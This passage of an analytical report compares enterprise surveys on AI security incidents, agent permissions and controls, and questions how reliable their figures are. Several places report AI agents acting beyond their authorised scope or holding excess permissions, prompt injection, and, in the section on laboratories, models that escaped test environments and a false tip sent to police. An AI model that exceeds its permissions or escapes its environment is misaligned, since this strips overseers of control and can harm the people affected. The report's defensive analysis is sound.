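Other surveys this year report AI incidents at much higher rates. For Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating AI agents. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* draws on a survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, half of them in the EU or UK and over a third in the technology industry.

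The survey with the largest sample, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, covered 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Pogorelec (2026) describes it in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, naming no sponsor but quoting the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, on the results. Three other surveys come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the consultancy Kroll (2026) and the security company Proofpoint, whose results CIO Influence (2026) reports.

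| Survey | Sponsor | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | IBM | A security incident involving an AI model or application, among breached organisations | 21% |
| Proofpoint | Proofpoint | A "suspicious or confirmed" AI-related incident | 42% |
| Vanson Bourne | Not named | Security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, among companies that deployed or scaled AI fast | 46% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | Agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | 53% |
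| Kiteworks | Kiteworks | Any of eight kinds of AI incident in 12 months, among organisations with AI deployed | 64% |
| EMA | Cequence | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Kroll | Kroll | A security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years | 76% |

Most of the spread comes from what each survey counts. EMA's 65% includes near misses. In TechInformed's breakdown, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact, and 36% reported that somebody had caught the problem before it did material harm. If a clerk at the insurer stops a false payment, that counts as a near miss, but it also shows that a control worked. The 29% is therefore the better measure of how often agents cause damage.

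Kiteworks includes events that involve no attacker. The two most common were staff exposing sensitive data to an AI tool (20% of all respondents) and the discovery of shadow AI (19%). Fewer respondents reported that an agent had exceeded its authorised scope (13%) or that they had experienced prompt injection or other manipulation (9%). Since 64% of respondents' organisations had deployed AI, the 13% is equivalent to about a fifth of those organisations. EMA reported a much higher rate, 65%, for what seems to be the same event, but it counted near misses and surveyed only organisations interested in agents. Kiteworks' headline rate of 80% also includes general incidents such as ransomware, though one passage of its report wrongly describes all the incidents as AI-related.

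The share of organisations reporting an incident also depends on the period a survey covers. Kroll's 76% over two years would be equivalent to a yearly rate of about 51% if having an incident in one year did not affect the chance of having one in the next. But the same organisations tend to be hit again, so the yearly rate would probably be somewhat higher.

People can report only the incidents they know about. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of staff at 750 organisations for the software company AvePoint, the share who did not know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. Suppose a careless company has two incidents a year and a 20% chance of noticing each, while a careful company has one incident and an 80% chance of noticing it. The careless company has a 36% chance of having an incident to report (1 − 0.8²),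 compared with 80% for the careful one. A survey of such companies would therefore find the careful ones more than twice as likely to report an incident, even though they had half as many.

The same effect makes the jump in shadow AI incidents that IBM reported, from 20% to 43%, hard to interpret. Staff may have used far more unapproved tools, or security teams may have started looking for them. Both probably happened, but if audits for unapproved AI really did fall, that would count against the second explanation.

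These surveys define incidents differently, so an average of their rates would not be meaningful. The insurer's board should use the survey whose definition matches the decision it has to make. Incidents with a measurable impact are relevant to a decision about insurance cover, while for training it is more useful to know how often staff paste confidential data into a chatbot.

### What organisations say they do

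The surveys are better evidence of practice than of incidents, because a security leader is more likely to know whether a control exists than whether someone has got past it. Some of the EMA results below come from *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026).

| Practice | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Apply access controls to AI models and data | 40% | IBM |
| Secure non-human identities in AI workflows | 46% | IBM |
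| Require a unique identity for every agent, and enforce it | 55% | EMA |
| Give agents only the access their tasks need | 33% | EMA |
| Check an agent's authorisation at the moment it acts | 34% | EMA |
| Can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, automatically | 32% | EMA |
| Lack a reliable inventory of agents | 47% | EMA |
| Include AI systems in the data inventory | 44% | Kiteworks |
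| Have a formal means of terminating an AI agent | 30% | Kiteworks |

The IBM figures, from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) and press accounts of the study, cover only breached organisations. "Secure" is also a broad term. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that, of the 46% of organisations that secure non-human identities, 36% monitor how those identities behave, which is only about 17% of the whole sample.

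EMA's most striking result is the gap between confidence and practice. Of its respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% provisioned agents with least privilege. At least 61% must therefore have been confident without doing so (94 + 67 − 100). They could be right, since an agent with broad standing permissions might need all of them, but somebody would have to check. When somebody checked the insurer's own claims assistant, they found it had a senior handler's permissions.

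Self-reports are unreliable even about controls. Kiteworks gives the share of organisations that have a way to terminate AI agents as 30% in some parts of its report and 21% in others. It reports that half of organisations can produce a full record of an AI system's data access within one business day, but the figure in a summary table is 27%. 33% of its respondents said they send AI access logs to a central monitoring platform, but only 29% said they generate such logs. Kiteworks acknowledges this last inconsistency and suggests that some respondents described their intentions or policies rather than their actual practice.

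Business managers give a similar impression in less detail. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Few people would tell an interviewer that their company's controls need no improvement, so this figure mostly reflects general sentiment. A more specific result is that 25% of the companies that had moved fast reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. The same share of managers, 87%, said that AI projects need faster authorisation, and 91% of those also wanted more effective oversight. About 79% therefore wanted both, which makes slow committees a poor solution.

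Across all these surveys, the share of organisations with a given technical control is usually between a quarter and a little over half. That range is probably about right for large companies. But the agreement between surveys is weaker confirmation than it seems, because nearly every sponsor sells something that closes the gap its survey describes. A vendor has little reason to publish a survey showing that customers are managing well, and none of these methods would reveal how many such results went unpublished.

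### Looking beyond the vendors

Academic surveys aren't meant to sell products, but they can have other problems. IBM's report cites one in which a team at the University of California, Berkeley, including Yujin Potter and Dawn Song, asked AI and security researchers whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. On a 100-point scale, respondents expected attackers to have an advantage of 31.7 within two years, 12.8 at five years and 0.46 at ten. According to Emerging Europe, 129 experts opened the survey and 34 finished it. Thirty-four opinions can't support such precise figures, and the survey covered expectations about the future rather than current practice.

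Official inspections are a better check on vendors' surveys because an outsider examines the system directly. Independent reviews of British government systems, for example, found gaps in basic security work. Those reviews covered general security in one country's government, so they cannot confirm any figure for AI. They do make it plausible that the basic weaknesses reported in the AI surveys are real, since government departments have no commercial reason to exaggerate them. Inspecting randomly chosen AI systems in a similar way would be more useful than conducting another large survey.

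### Whether the practices reduce harm

The average breach in IBM's 2026 study cost $4.99 million. Breaches cost an average of $225,622 less than that at organisations that used identity and access management, and $213,478 less at those that used encryption. The difference for security automation is much larger because IBM compares organisations that used AI and automation extensively, whose breaches averaged $4.00 million, with those that used none, whose breaches averaged $5.93 million. The extensive users took 215 days to identify and contain a breach, compared with 280 days for those that used none.

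These differences are associations. A well-run organisation tends to have experienced staff, tested backups and a plan for the first day of an emergency, as well as good identity management, encryption and automation. The study looks at each factor separately and does not adjust for the quality of the whole programme.

Suppose a breach costs a well-run company $4 million and a badly run one $6 million, with or without automation. If there are equal numbers of each, and 80% of the well-run companies use automation but only 20% of the badly run ones do, breaches will cost an average of $4.4 million at companies that use it and $5.6 million at those that don't. Automation would seem to save $1.2 million, over 60% of the gap that IBM reports, even though it has no effect in this example.

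The 2025 report contains good evidence of something like this. It lists 21 factors associated with lower breach costs, and the differences add up to about $3.8 million, when the average breach that year cost $4.44 million. No organisation could remove most of the cost of a breach by adopting all 21, so the factors must largely be measuring the same thing. One of them is "quantum security tools", which were associated with costs $196,951 lower, slightly more than the $189,838 for identity management. These tools mainly protect against future computers able to break today's encryption, and it is hard to see how they could have made a breach in 2024 cheaper. A more natural explanation is that organisations with the money and foresight to buy them handle breaches well for other reasons.

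Every organisation in the study had a breach, so the study can compare only how expensive breaches were. Access controls and encryption are supposed to prevent breaches or make stolen data useless, and an organisation where they fully succeeded would not be in the sample. The figures could therefore understate the benefit of a control that works mostly by prevention, even while confounding overstates it, and nobody can work out the net error from the published numbers.

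Two surveys bear more directly on prevention. Kroll found that 89% of organisations with very low cyber maturity had had an AI incident, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Kiteworks reports a larger difference, from 91% in its lowest tier to 34% in its highest. Better-run organisations should also notice more of their incidents, which would raise their reported rates, so the true difference might be larger.

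That supports the controls, but only weakly. The same person reports both the controls and the incidents, and someone who has just been through an incident may judge the controls more harshly. Kiteworks' top tier contains only 32 organisations, so a few different answers would change its rate noticeably. Kiteworks also states in its report that organisations in the lowest tier document *fewer* incidents because they are less able to see them, which is inconsistent with a rate of 91%.

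Direct tests are more convincing for particular controls, because the tester can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Anthropic, for example, tested prompt injections with and without its detectors. Such a test does not measure how much harm the control prevents in practice. A large company could estimate this better by introducing a control in randomly chosen business units first, then comparing their losses and near misses with those of the other units until they have it too. Because serious incidents are rare, this would need many units or several companies willing to pool their results. Cyber insurers are well placed to organise it, since they see claims from thousands of customers and can ask about controls before an incident occurs.

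Until then, it is reasonable to start with cheap controls that block an attack by design, such as removing permissions an agent never uses, and to test them. Expensive controls whose evidence of benefit comes from surveys should come later.

### AI laboratories and threat intelligence

These surveys contain very little information about AI laboratories. Technology companies made up 10% of IBM's 2025 sample, or about 60 organisations, and the report puts all software and hardware firms in that category. Technology companies make up 36% of Kiteworks' sample, which also doesn't separate the few that train advanced models from those that sell ordinary software. Ponemon measures the size of a breach by the number of compromised records, which suits laboratories badly because a thief who copies a laboratory's most valuable model takes only one set of weights.

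Most public knowledge of laboratories' security therefore comes from what they publish about themselves, including safety policies, test results and accounts of incidents such as the models that escaped from test environments and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Those accounts are more detailed than anything in a survey, but they come from companies that chose to look for incidents and publish what they found. A laboratory that has disclosed five incidents may well be safer than one that has disclosed none. Outsiders also cannot calculate an incident rate without knowing how many systems each laboratory runs and how thoroughly it searched.

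There is even less evidence on threat intelligence for AI. IBM's 2025 report associates threat intelligence with breach costs that are $211,906 lower, one of the larger differences in its list, but this figure covers threat intelligence in general and is subject to the same confounding as the other factors. IBM's list of AI governance practices does not include threat intelligence. Neither do the 11 security controls and 19 AI governance capabilities that Kiteworks scores, so a company could get full marks from Kiteworks without anyone following attacks on AI systems.

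The nearest figure is from the Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents, while 44% had low confidence or none. This may mean that few organisations have good intelligence on agents, since detection depends partly on knowing what to look for, but it could equally reflect missing logs. Ponemon could distinguish between these explanations by also asking each organisation that has had an AI incident whether anyone had published a warning about the method before the attack, and whether the warning had reached someone with the authority to act on it.
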